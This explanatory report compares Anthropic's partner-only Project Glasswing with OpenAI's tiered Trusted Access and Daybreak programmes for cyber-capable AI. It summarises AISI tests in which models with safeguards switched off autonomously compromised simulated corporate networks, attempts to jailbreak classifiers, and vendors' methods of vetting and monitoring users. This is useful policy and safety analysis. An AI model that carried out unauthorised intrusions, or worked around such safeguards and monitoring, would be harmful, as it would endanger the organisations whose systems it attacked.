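# AI that can hack: restricting it to a few partners or equipping trusted defenders

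## Cyber-capable AI and the two policies for it

Cyber-capable AI is AI that can find software flaws, write working attacks on them or break into computer networks, at or near the level of a human expert. By spring 2026 two American companies had such models and had to decide who should get them. Anthropic, which makes Claude, gave its most capable model to a small group of selected organisations, a policy called partner-only access. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, argued for tiered access, in which many more defenders would get such models, with stricter checks on users of more capable or permissive ones. Both policies are meant to make use of time, because a software flaw is dangerous mainly between when somebody finds it and when everybody has repaired it.

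### The life of a software flaw

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in how someone has configured it, that lets a person do something they should not be able to do. For example, suppose a programmer writes a routine for opening photographs that reads the picture's size from the start of each file and uses it without checking it. A file with a false size makes the program write past the end of the memory reserved for the picture. The flaw may stay in the code for years while other companies copy the routine into their own products.

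Eventually someone finds the flaw, who may be an engineer at the company that makes the software, an outside researcher, a criminal or an intelligence service. To break in, the finder still has to build an exploit, which is code or a procedure that uses the vulnerability. In this case it would be a photograph with a false size, chosen so that the surplus data lands where the machine will run it as instructions. Until a fix exists, the flaw is called a zero-day, because the maker has had zero days to repair it. Even a careful hospital or bank is exposed then, since it has no fix to install.

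A well-meaning researcher reports the flaw privately to the software's maker and usually withholds the details until a fix is ready. This step is called disclosure. The maker then reproduces the flaw, changes the code and tests the change. Testing takes time, but it is needed because a faulty update can itself cause disruption. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) cites the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that disrupted airports around the world in 2024.

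Once the maker publishes the fix, the flaw becomes an n-day, a vulnerability with a published remedy that some systems have not installed. This can be a better time to attack, because anyone who compares the old code with the new can see where the flaw was, and every machine without the fix is still vulnerable. Administrators often have to wait to install the patch, because they must test it against their own systems and may have to interrupt a service. Some old equipment never receives the patch. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that if defenders go on working mainly at human speed, attackers will find and exploit flaws faster than legitimate users can develop and deploy patches. A model that speeds up discovery therefore helps defenders only to the extent that the later steps keep up, and Ee and Kraprayoon judge that frontier AI has so far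 helped much more with discovering flaws than with developing patches.

### Why one skill serves both sides

Attackers and defenders search for vulnerabilities in the same way, by reading a program's code to find inputs that would make it do something its author did not intend. They differ only in what they do next. The defender reports the vulnerability to the program's maker, while the attacker uses it to break in. Defenders also routinely write exploits, since a working demonstration helps a maker tell a serious report from a mistaken one, and companies pay penetration testers to attack their own networks. The text of a request for an exploit therefore often doesn't reveal whether an attacker or a defender sent it. Because of this dual-use problem, the two policies concern who the users are as much as which requests a model will fulfill.

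Developers cannot easily keep hacking ability out of their models. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) says that companies invest heavily, for commercial reasons, in models that understand and write code well, and that those abilities carry straight over to finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, takes a similar view. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI sees the ability to attack as increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy that requires no specific training.

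AI may not help attackers and defenders equally. CNAS's *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from another Washington think tank, notes that defenders have long had to secure everything they own while an attacker needs to succeed only once, and it warns that frontier AI may widen the gap. Defenders also have advantages. A program's maker has its full source code, and wherever people install a fix, it shuts out every attacker who relied on that flaw. Before the models of 2026 existed, CSET's *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), from Georgetown University, collected nine arguments from the literature that the offence has the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that the defence does.

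### What the models can do

AISI has tested the cyber skills of AI models since 2023, and its results are the best public record of how those skills have grown. Its simpler tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a target system to retrieve hidden text. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the model, which Anthropic had just given to its partners, succeeded at them 73 per cent of the time.

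Such challenges test one skill at a time, whereas a real intrusion combines many steps across many machines. AISI therefore built cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model must complete an entire attack. "The Last Ones" simulates a corporate network and requires 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time, averaged 16. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens (word fragments used to measure a model's work), and scores were still rising when the budget ran out.

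These figures were out of date within a few weeks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also completed "Cooling Tower", a second range that the earlier version had failed to complete, in 3 of 10 attempts. That range centres on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment.

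The two ranges had no human defenders and few defensive tools, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. The attack also began with access to the network. AISI therefore concluded from the first results only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once somebody had given it access.

For the pace of change AISI uses a different measure. It assigns each task in a set of short, self-contained cyber tasks the time that a human expert would need, and then works out the task length at which a given model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model of 2025, that length was 16 minutes. AISI fits an exponential curve to the best models of each period, so that the length after t months is

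H(t) = H₀ · 2^(t/d)

where H₀ is the length at the start and d is the doubling time in months. In November 2025 AISI put d at 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, counted from late 2024. The difference is large: a doubling time of 8 months multiplies the length by about 2.8 in a year, and one of 4.7 months by about 5.9. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then came out well above both curves, and AISI did not claim to know whether they marked a new trend or a single jump.

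The estimate deserves some caution. Experts timed only a little over a third of the tasks, and AISI relies on their guesses for the rest. Only six tasks take a human eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the set can no longer measure the best models properly. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, which keeps models comparable over the years but understates what they can do. However, the estimate made before Mythos stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model is left out. AISI also derives a similar doubling time, 4.2 months, from figures for general software tasks published by the research organisation METR.

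AISI's most recent result, of 1 December 2026, comes from a harder network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive research, with three separate systems of accounts and permissions, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and protective software on its machines, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The models had a computer on the network but no login, and their task was to recover the scrambled password of the chief administrator account in the research division. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, according to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. An older OpenAI model,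 GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. The median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI had spent five months building the range, and it described the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

That phrase is fair as a description of the models' skill, since a larger budget or a human guide could well improve their scores. As a forecast of real break-ins, however, the test favours the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that make the public versions refuse such work. A set-up error also let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to block, so the runs show what an intruder can do inside a network but are little evidence of its ability to get in. One standard Windows protection for stored passwords was off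 for technical reasons, and nobody was monitoring the alarms. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the security company Irregular, reports that the model consistently found and exploited serious vulnerabilities across a range of targets, but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. It scored 52 per cent for evading detection, against 51 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so on this evidence the newer model had become much better at breaking in but hardly any better at staying hidden.

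Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises organisations on cyber defence, interpreted the results similarly. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, wrote that they did not prove that AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided, given the security practices his agency commonly sees.

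### The two policies, and a third

Anthropic was the first to act on results of this kind. On 7 April 2026 it announced *Project Glasswing* (2026), in which companies such as Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, together with the Linux Foundation, would use Mythos Preview to look for flaws in widely used software. Anthropic said it was "giving their defenders a head start with our newest frontier model". A head start is the time between defenders getting a capability and attackers getting an equal one. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) reported the same day that Anthropic did not plan to make the model generally available, because it expected attackers to exploit a broad release.

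OpenAI answered on 29 April with an action plan, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026). Without naming Anthropic, the plan describes an approach that treats these systems as too dangerous for broad defensive use and limits them to a very small number of partners. OpenAI rejects that approach, arguing that attackers will not wait, and proposes instead to "responsibly equip and accelerate trusted defenders faster than adversaries can adapt". It calls this controlled acceleration, which means distributing the systems quickly and widely to defenders it trusts, with monitoring and the power to withdraw access.

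The action plan is a company's proposal to governments and has no legal force. The company sells access to the models and already ran a programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, of the kind the plan recommends. Anthropic also had interests of its own when it described its model as too dangerous to release. These interests don't make the arguments wrong, but each company was judging a policy it had already adopted.

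A vocabulary for comparing the two existed before either. In May 2025 Ee, Covino and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetry by Design*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposed what they called differential access: shaping who gets AI cyber capabilities, and when, so that defenders gain more than attackers. The report sets out three approaches, which a later memo, IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access*, summarises:

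- Promote Access is for lower-risk capabilities. The developer opens them to everyone and actively encourages important defenders to adopt them.
- Manage Access is for medium-risk capabilities. The developer controls distribution and gives priority to certain defenders.
- Deny by Default is for the highest-risk capabilities, those comparable to a nation-state's. Only select defenders get them.

All three approaches put defenders first, and the last one denies access to everyone else. A developer is supposed to start by assessing what the model can do and what harm it could cause. It then sets its goals and judges possible recipients by how securely they could handle the model and how much depends on them. It chooses an approach only after these steps.

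Partner-only access belongs at or near Deny by Default on this scale, while tiered access is mostly a form of Manage Access. IAPS's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* describes OpenAI's programme as the less restricted of the two, open to vetted companies and independent security professionals. The programme's lowest tier, for ordinary users who want to secure their own code, comes close to Promote Access. The labels are somewhat flexible. Ee and Kraprayoon, who both worked on the 2025 report, discuss Glasswing under the heading of managed access. They also note that the report suggested small coalitions between AI developers and organisations such as Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, and all three became Glasswing partners.

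The scale ties the approach to a capability's risk, so a developer can move along it as circumstances change, and Anthropic has done so. It began with roughly 50 partners, and in June its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more. On 6 October Anthropic opened a three-tier programme that security professionals can apply to, and moved the Glasswing members into one of the tiers. The two policies remain distinct, but by the end of 2026 they no longer corresponded neatly to two companies.

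The third possibility is unrestricted release, in which a developer offers a cyber-capable model to anyone without special safeguards, or publishes it as an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run outside the developer's control. Much of the case for this rests on drawbacks of managed access that Ee and Kraprayoon identify: it delays the benefits of new models, makes a developer's claims about them hard for outsiders to check, and divides organisations into those with the technology and those without it. Unrestricted release would avoid all three.

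The objection to open release is that a developer cannot take the model back. OpenAI rejects unrestricted release because its plan depends on monitoring how people use a model and reducing or removing their access if they abuse it. A developer can't do this once people run the model on their own computers. They can also remove its safeguards, which would leave it much like the two Astra models as AISI tested them. The IAPS scale reserves open access for lower-risk capabilities, and the ability to take over a hardened network, even a simulated one, is hard to count among them. However, the choice does not rest with OpenAI and Anthropic alone. Haigh, whom Help Net Security quotes, expects open-weight models with comparable cyber skills during 2027.

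## Limiting access to a few partners

Project Glasswing is the main example of partner-only access. Anthropic wrote the programme's rules in April 2026 and changed many of them over the following months, partly because of outside criticism.

### How Project Glasswing works

Anthropic chose the partners itself. At the launch it named eleven: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. It described the more than 40 others only as organisations that build or maintain critical software infrastructure. Anthropic explained its criteria more fully when it added members in June. It wrote that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New members also had to meet security requirements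 before they got the model, because an intruder in a partner's poorly secured network might be able to use it too.

The partners had access to Claude Mythos Preview either directly from Anthropic or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, after which partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also gave $4 million to organisations that support the security of open-source software, which volunteers often maintain and whose code anyone may read and reuse.

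Partners could use the model only for defence. Anthropic expected them to search code for flaws, test finished programs without looking at the source code, secure the devices on their networks and run penetration tests. A model that refused to carry out attacks would have been little use for penetration tests.

A partner that finds a flaw in its own product can repair it without telling anyone else. Flaws in other people's software need a longer procedure, and Anthropic has one for flaws it finds with its own models, mostly in open-source projects. For some findings, one of six outside security firms reproduces the flaw, judges its severity and writes a report for the project's maintainers. Anthropic sends others directly, without this check, for example when maintainers ask for them. According to Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the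 company labels reports that began with an AI model, includes a possible patch where it has one, and tries to agree on a pace with a project before sending it large numbers of reports.

The maintainers then have 90 days before Anthropic makes the flaw public, if it reports the flaw in 2026. From 1 January 2027 the limit will be 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for all others, or until a patch is released, if that comes sooner. Maintainers who are making progress can ask for another 14 days. If attackers are already using the flaw, Anthropic aims for 7 days. It generally waits 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to install the fix.

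Keeping a flaw secret protects users only until someone else finds it, which becomes more likely as more models are able to. But under the shorter limits, a flaw may be published before the maintainers have a fix, and attackers would learn of it. Anthropic reported in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, which would fit within the new limits. It also reported that some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they could not keep up.

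### From fifty partners to an application form

In April Anthropic said it wanted its customers eventually to use models of this class at scale, once it had safeguards to block the most dangerous outputs. On 2 June it announced that about 150 more organisations, in more than 15 countries, would join the first group. Many of these organisations were in industries such as power, water, healthcare and communications. Reuters' *Anthropic Mythos access to quadruple to about 200 Glasswing partners* (2026) put the total at roughly 200. A week later Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) put it at more than 200 companies and governments.

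On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, came with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen for dangerous requests and pass them to a weaker model. The Glasswing partners received Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with the cyber safeguards lifted. Anthropic said it would keep adding partners in consultation with the US government and planned a trusted-access programme that security organisations could apply to. Dianne Penn, who leads product management for Anthropic's research, said there was no clear timeline, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

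In August Anthropic widened access to Mythos 5 without giving the new users direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access carries the greatest risk, because a malicious user can try to steer the model towards harmful work. A user who can only receive a particular output, such as a patch or a security alert, can do much less damage. Anthropic therefore put Mythos 5 inside its scanning product, Claude Security, and began working with other companies to build it into theirs. Claude Security customers can have Mythos 5 search code they own and receive a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but they cannot ask the model for an exploit.

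The application programme opened on 6 October, expanding a scheme that had covered only Anthropic's less restricted models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers, all of which include Mythos models. The second tier's name refers to red teams, which attack an organisation with its permission to test its defences.

| Tier | Who may apply | Main uses | Approved users | Target time for a decision |
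|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to intrusions, analysing malicious software, checking whether suspected flaws are real | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations only | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits, building attack tools | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Organisations only | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and transfers between banks | Up to 25 | None |

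Anthropic asks for more evidence at higher tiers. An individual applying for Defense Access must show government ID and describe the work. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation can apply for Red Team Access only if it has been registered for at least a year, employs at least two testers with certificates in offensive security and supplies a sample of recent work. In every tier, Anthropic forbids mass destruction of data, physical damage, extortion and election interference, among other things. Approval covers only an organisation's own code and systems, and a company needs separate permission to use the model for its clients.

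The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* moves the original Glasswing partners into Specialized Access, with no new approval needed for current models. But the most restrictive form of the policy had ended six months after it began, since an independent researcher with a paid subscription could now apply to use a Mythos model. The price had also fallen. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the successor offered in November at $8 and $40 per million tokens, about a third of the price of Mythos Preview.

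### Why start with so few

The main argument for partner-only access is that some organisations can protect many others. If a browser maker fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safe from it. A hospital that finds the same flaw can only report it and wait for a fix. It therefore makes sense to give the model first to the organisations whose code many others depend on. Anthropic makes this argument when it says that fixing flaws in its partners' code reduces the risk for the many organisations that rely on that code.

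This argument is sound for shared software, but attackers also exploit weaknesses particular to one organisation. It may have set up its network badly, given too many people administrator rights or written software that nobody else uses. Apple and Microsoft cannot fix those weaknesses. The organisation needs a capable model of its own to address them, or somebody who will use one for it.

A small group is also easier to supervise. Anthropic can examine each organisation beforehand, learn what its ordinary use looks like and call someone there when a request looks odd. This depends on records, and since June Anthropic has by default kept all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days. However, a large software company may employ thousands of engineers, so even a few partners could give many people access to the model. The limits of 75 and 25 users in the higher tiers restrict that number more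 directly than a short list of companies does. There have also been reports of unauthorised access to Mythos, so selecting the partners was not enough to keep everyone else out.

Finally, a developer can easily admit more users later, but it cannot undo an attack. That mattered most in April and May, when Anthropic said that no company had safeguards strong enough for a public release. On 2 June it said that it had still not developed them, but on 9 June it released Fable 5 with safeguards that it called robust enough for general use. As evidence, it cited more than 1,000 hours of outside attempts that had produced no universal jailbreak, meaning a method that gets around the safeguards for almost any kind of request. But it also disclosed that AISI had made progress towards one in a short period of testing. As such safeguards improve, the case for keeping a whole model from the public weakens,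 although defenders whose work the safeguards block will still need a version without them.

### The adaptation buffer

Starting with a small group makes sense only if the time gained is useful. That time is called the adaptation buffer, a term that probably comes from Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member. It is the period between the first demonstration of a dangerous capability and its wide availability, during which society can prepare.

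Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that the world cannot permanently keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands, as governments have tried to do with nuclear weapons. The first system with a new capability is usually expensive to build and run, but later ones are cheaper, so the number of people who could misuse it keeps growing. Trying to stop all of them would require increasing control over what people do with computers. Toner thinks it is more realistic, and less authoritarian, to accept that the capability will spread and make good use of the time before it does. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had earlier made the related argument that as it gets harder to control who has advanced AI, society also has to reduce the harm it does once people have it.

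The buffer begins when somebody demonstrates the capability, but the head start that Anthropic wanted to give its partners begins only when defenders can use that capability. Every month that a developer takes to choose partners, or that an organisation takes to meet the security requirements, uses up the buffer without adding to the head start.

A single developer also cannot decide how long the buffer lasts. Anthropic kept the buffer from ending in April by holding back Mythos Preview. After that, its length depended on how soon another company reached the same level and how that company released its model. In June, Anthropic expected many other developers to have such models within 6 to 12 months, between December 2026 and June 2027. OpenAI was faster. In AISI's tests, GPT-5.5 matched the first Mythos result on a simulated company network within weeks. This took the timing out of Anthropic's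 control but did not by itself end the buffer, because attackers do not necessarily get a capability when a second company develops it.

The time also helps little if defenders cannot use it. By May, Anthropic believed that finding flaws was no longer the hard part and that progress depended on how fast people could verify, report and fix them. CyberScoop cites a joint report by three security organisations (the Cloud Security Alliance, the SANS Institute and OWASP), which concluded that organisations were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term because attackers with AI would find and exploit flaws faster than defenders could patch them.

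A patch can endanger those who don't install it, because it helps attackers locate the flaw. Axios reports that in one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos wrote an exploit for an already public flaw in the core of Windows in 31 minutes. Once attackers had a model of similar skill, a company that takes a month to install updates would be exposed for nearly all of that month. Attackers can therefore use the flaws that partners fix during the buffer against anyone who hasn't installed the fixes by the time it ends.

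Toner's argument therefore supports partner-only access as a first step but counts against keeping it for long. If the delay is meant to let society adapt, much of society has to take part. Anthropic conceded this when it wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber capabilities. The 200 or so members it had in June were at most one in a thousand of those.

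### The defenders left outside

For the first six weeks, Anthropic required participants to keep their discoveries confidential, according to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*. Critics objected that this left smaller organisations exposed. Under such a rule, if two companies used the same faulty component and only one was a partner, the partner could protect itself, while the other might not hear of the danger until the component's maker published a fix.

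On 18 May Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, arguing that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent cyber risks (Quartz, 2026). Financial regulators had been privately pressing for something similar because Project Glasswing excluded most of the authorities that supervise banks, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*. On the day of Gottheimer's letter, Anthropic announced that partners could share threat information with others who might have the same vulnerabilities (Reuters, *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*, 2026).

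Anthropic said the partners had asked for the confidentiality agreements, Tech Brew reports. That is plausible, since no company wants others to discuss a flaw in its product before it has fixed it, and ordinary disclosure practice also requires secrecy until then. But the request suggests that the original terms suited people inside the programme better than those outside it. The new terms allow partners to warn others but do not require them to.

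Many outsiders wanted the model itself, not only the shared findings. By June, organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, according to Axios. Some governments and companies abroad were also left waiting. Lobbying favours organisations that Anthropic already knows or that can afford to press their case. A small water company may need help more than a large bank does, but it is much less likely to get it this way.

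Anthropic replies that publicly available models can already find many flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones, so defenders outside the partner group were not helpless. It also argues that products such as Claude Security suit organisations without security experts, which could do little with direct access to Mythos. In August, Anthropic also created a fund of $35 million in credits for groups that help open-source projects find and repair flaws. These measures meet much of the objection, but most of them came late. Customers first got Mythos 5 through Claude Security more than four months after the partners had received Mythos Preview, and only if they paid for Anthropic's plan for large organisations. If Anthropic's forecast of 6 to 12 months was right, this delay took up a large part of the time available.

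### What outsiders can check

A company that tells the public its model is too dangerous to release also implies that the model is very good, and outsiders cannot easily test either claim. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, called the project a fantastic publicity move, denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and objected that Anthropic was withholding details and asking for trust. Anthropic also kept much of the membership secret. It declined to name the participants it added in June, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026).

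Schneier's doubt looks too strong as applied to the model's general skill. In tests by AISI, which is independent of Anthropic, Mythos Preview did better than every earlier model at carrying out a complete attack. But those tests measured intrusion into simulated networks, and Schneier's remark was about finding flaws in real software. The public figures on that came mainly from Anthropic and its partners, who had reasons to want the project to look successful.

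Anthropic has a legitimate reason for withholding details, because describing a flaw before people have repaired it puts them at risk. But outsiders then have to take its claims on trust, so it publishes a ledger of hashes. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a text. Nobody can work out the text from its hash, but anyone who later sees the text can repeat the calculation and check that the hashes match. Even a slight change to the text produces a different hash. Anthropic publishes a hash for each finding it has reported or plans to report, and reveals the details when the disclosure period ends. By 2 November the ledger had 7,349 entries.

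The ledger prevents Anthropic from inventing an impressive flaw afterwards and pretending to have found it months before, provided that somebody kept a copy. The copy is necessary because the date beside each entry comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash first appeared. Nobody can tell from a hash whether a flaw that is still secret is real or serious. For that the public depends on the outside firms, which had confirmed 94 per cent of the 6,376 findings they had reviewed. Anthropic engaged those firms, so their judgement is better evidence than its own but not fully independent. The ledger also doesn't cover what partners found in their own products.

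Still, the ledger has let outsiders check whether Anthropic keeps its promises. The security company VulnCheck examined the dashboard that includes the ledger nearly three weeks after the dashboard opened. It found that Anthropic had missed its own 90-day deadline for publishing the details of 10 findings. The dashboard also showed only 27 repaired flaws, although Anthropic had announced 88 published advisories. By November, Anthropic had published the details of many more findings. It also counted 733 official identifiers across the whole ledger, some of them for findings whose details were still secret.

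### One company as gatekeeper

Partner-only access also gives the developer power over other companies, a worry raised in the Axios headline about "kingmakers". Several of the eleven launch partners, including CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, and their competitors could reasonably fear that early use of the best model would help them win customers. Anthropic included Google, which develops rival models, and this is some evidence that it didn't choose partners to suit its own commercial interests. But even if the choice was fair, one company made it, and a competitor that Anthropic leaves out can't get the same model elsewhere.

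The October rules are an improvement because they specify who may apply and what evidence an applicant needs, but they still leave a good deal to Anthropic's judgement. Anthropic says it considers an applicant's legal environment, including the risk that somebody could compel the applicant to hand over access, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or the police. These concerns are sensible, but acting on them requires a private company to judge how far it trusts particular governments. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access in its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A rejected applicant may reapply to Anthropic after seven days.

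At the launch Anthropic suggested that an independent body, with members from business and government, might eventually be best placed to run this work. Such a body could decide on access without selling the model or competing with the applicants. In late 2026 Anthropic still made the decisions, reviewing applications for the highest tier together with the US government. This joint review provides a check on the company, but it means a foreign applicant must satisfy both. Existing partners also depend on both for continued access. In June a US government order led Anthropic to suspend Mythos 5.

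## Opening access in tiers to vetted defenders

Anthropic began by giving access to a few organisations it chose. OpenAI let security workers apply for access from the start and reserved only its most permissive models for a smaller group. OpenAI has changed the name and levels of its scheme several times since February 2026.

### The first tiers

OpenAI opened Trusted Access for Cyber in February for people whose legitimate work its models kept refusing to help with. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote on his blog that individuals could submit a photo of a government-issued ID, which the company Persona processed, and then get fewer refusals from OpenAI's models on security questions. OpenAI also offered more permissive models to a limited set of organisations.

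On 14 April, a week after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, OpenAI said it was expanding its trusted access programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (OpenAI, 2026) introduced higher tiers and a model for them, GPT-5.4-Cyber. OpenAI had trained this version of GPT-5.4 to refuse less and to reverse-engineer binaries, which means working out what a program does without its source code. Defenders need that skill to study malicious software, which usually comes without source code. OpenAI first gave the model to security vendors, organisations and researchers it had vetted.

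In the same post, OpenAI argued that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted objective criteria and strong identity checks, and it planned to automate more of the decisions over time. Under such rules, a two-person security firm would not need a contact at OpenAI to get access. In April, however, only the lower tiers came close to working this way. OpenAI still chose who got its best tools, much as Anthropic did, and Willison pointed out that anyone who wanted them had to apply through a separate Google form.

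### The action plan's five pillars

OpenAI's action plan of 29 April made the access programme part of a larger proposal to governments. OpenAI divided it into five pillars:

- Democratising cyber defence. OpenAI would extend trusted access to all levels of government, to companies whose work protects thousands or millions of others, to small operators of essential services and, over time, to allied countries. Among industries it would start with finance.
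- Coordination. Governments and AI companies would agree on what the threats are and exchange information about attackers faster. A government could run a hub where companies share warnings in real time.
- Security of the models. OpenAI would protect them against theft, leaks, dishonest employees and distillation, in which someone trains a copy on a model's answers.
- Visibility and control. OpenAI would watch how people use the permissive models and keep the power to restrict them.
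- Help for ordinary users. ChatGPT users already send more than 15 million messages a month asking whether something is a scam.

The third pillar supports the first, because checking users achieves little if an attacker can steal the model.

### How OpenAI checks, watches and removes users

Under the plan, OpenAI places users in tiers based on their identity, their intended use, the security of their own systems and how much their work would help defence. Higher tiers also require legal attestations, which are formal statements to OpenAI. An organisation may attest, for example, that its login system resists phishing. This gives an honest organisation a reason to check its systems before signing and gives OpenAI clear grounds for cutting off one that signed falsely, though it will not stop a determined liar.

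Approved users may not share or sell their access. OpenAI's help page *Trusted Access for Cyber* allows them to test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test.

Once a user starts work, automated classifiers screen requests for abuse as they come in, and OpenAI later compares the user's activity with intelligence about known attackers. The second check can expose a stolen account or a hostile user whose individual requests looked harmless.

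Both checks require OpenAI to see what users do, so for its permissive models it may restrict zero data retention, which means not keeping a customer's prompts and answers. It may also restrict access through other companies' platforms, where it knows less about the user. These restrictions are a drawback for some defenders. If a bank asks a model to examine its systems, the answers may list flaws the bank has not yet repaired, and it has good reason not to want another company to store that list.

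If the risk rises, OpenAI can block more requests, slow an account down, cut its quota or make the user log in again. It can also move the user to a lower tier or remove access. The steps short of removal are useful because a penetration tester can look much like an attacker, and a mistaken removal could leave a company without help during an intrusion. But even after removal, a user still has any exploits the model has already written for them.

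A criminal who cannot pass the checks may try to steal the account of someone who has. Since 1 June OpenAI has required individuals with access to its most permissive models to turn on stronger account protection. Organisations can instead attest that their own login system resists phishing. A typical method is a physical key that responds only to the genuine website, so a fake login page can't collect a usable login. This blocks phishing, the easiest way to steal an account, but an intruder who already controls a defender's computer can wait for the owner to log in.

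### From GPT-5.5-Cyber to Daybreak

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (7 May 2026) sets out three levels of access and compares them using a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. When a user asks for a working exploit, the ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses and offers safer help, such as a program that checks for vulnerable versions. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access writes the exploit and a vulnerable server to try it on. It refuses to test the exploit on a live website, but GPT-5.5-Cyber runs the test.

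The middle level was for most defensive work, including reviewing code, analysing malware and checking patches. It still blocked requests to steal passwords, hide in a network or attack other people's systems. GPT-5.5-Cyber was for authorised attacks such as penetration tests, and OpenAI gave it first to defenders of critical infrastructure.

OpenAI said that it had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less and did not expect it to be much more skilled than the ordinary model. An attacker who got into the top tier would therefore have gained fewer refusals but little extra skill. But OpenAI described the version it released in June as "both more permissive and more capable", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). Admitting the wrong person became more serious because the top tier now offered skills that the public models lacked.

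OpenAI now calls its cyber defence programme Daybreak, a name that dates from May. On 10 August the company added two levels, Blue and Red, and announced plans for stronger barriers against unauthorised users, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026). Trusted Access for Cyber continues as Daybreak Access, according to an OpenAI support page. Blue gives verified defenders OpenAI's main models with fewer restrictions. Red gives approved organisations specialised models for more sensitive work, beginning with GPT-5.6-Cyber.

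OpenAI measured the difference with an internal test of advanced requests, such as chaining exploits or getting past a login. GPT-5.6-Cyber under Red completed 95.0 per cent of them, according to *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*. The earlier GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3 per cent. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent in its ordinary form and 2.0 per cent under Blue.

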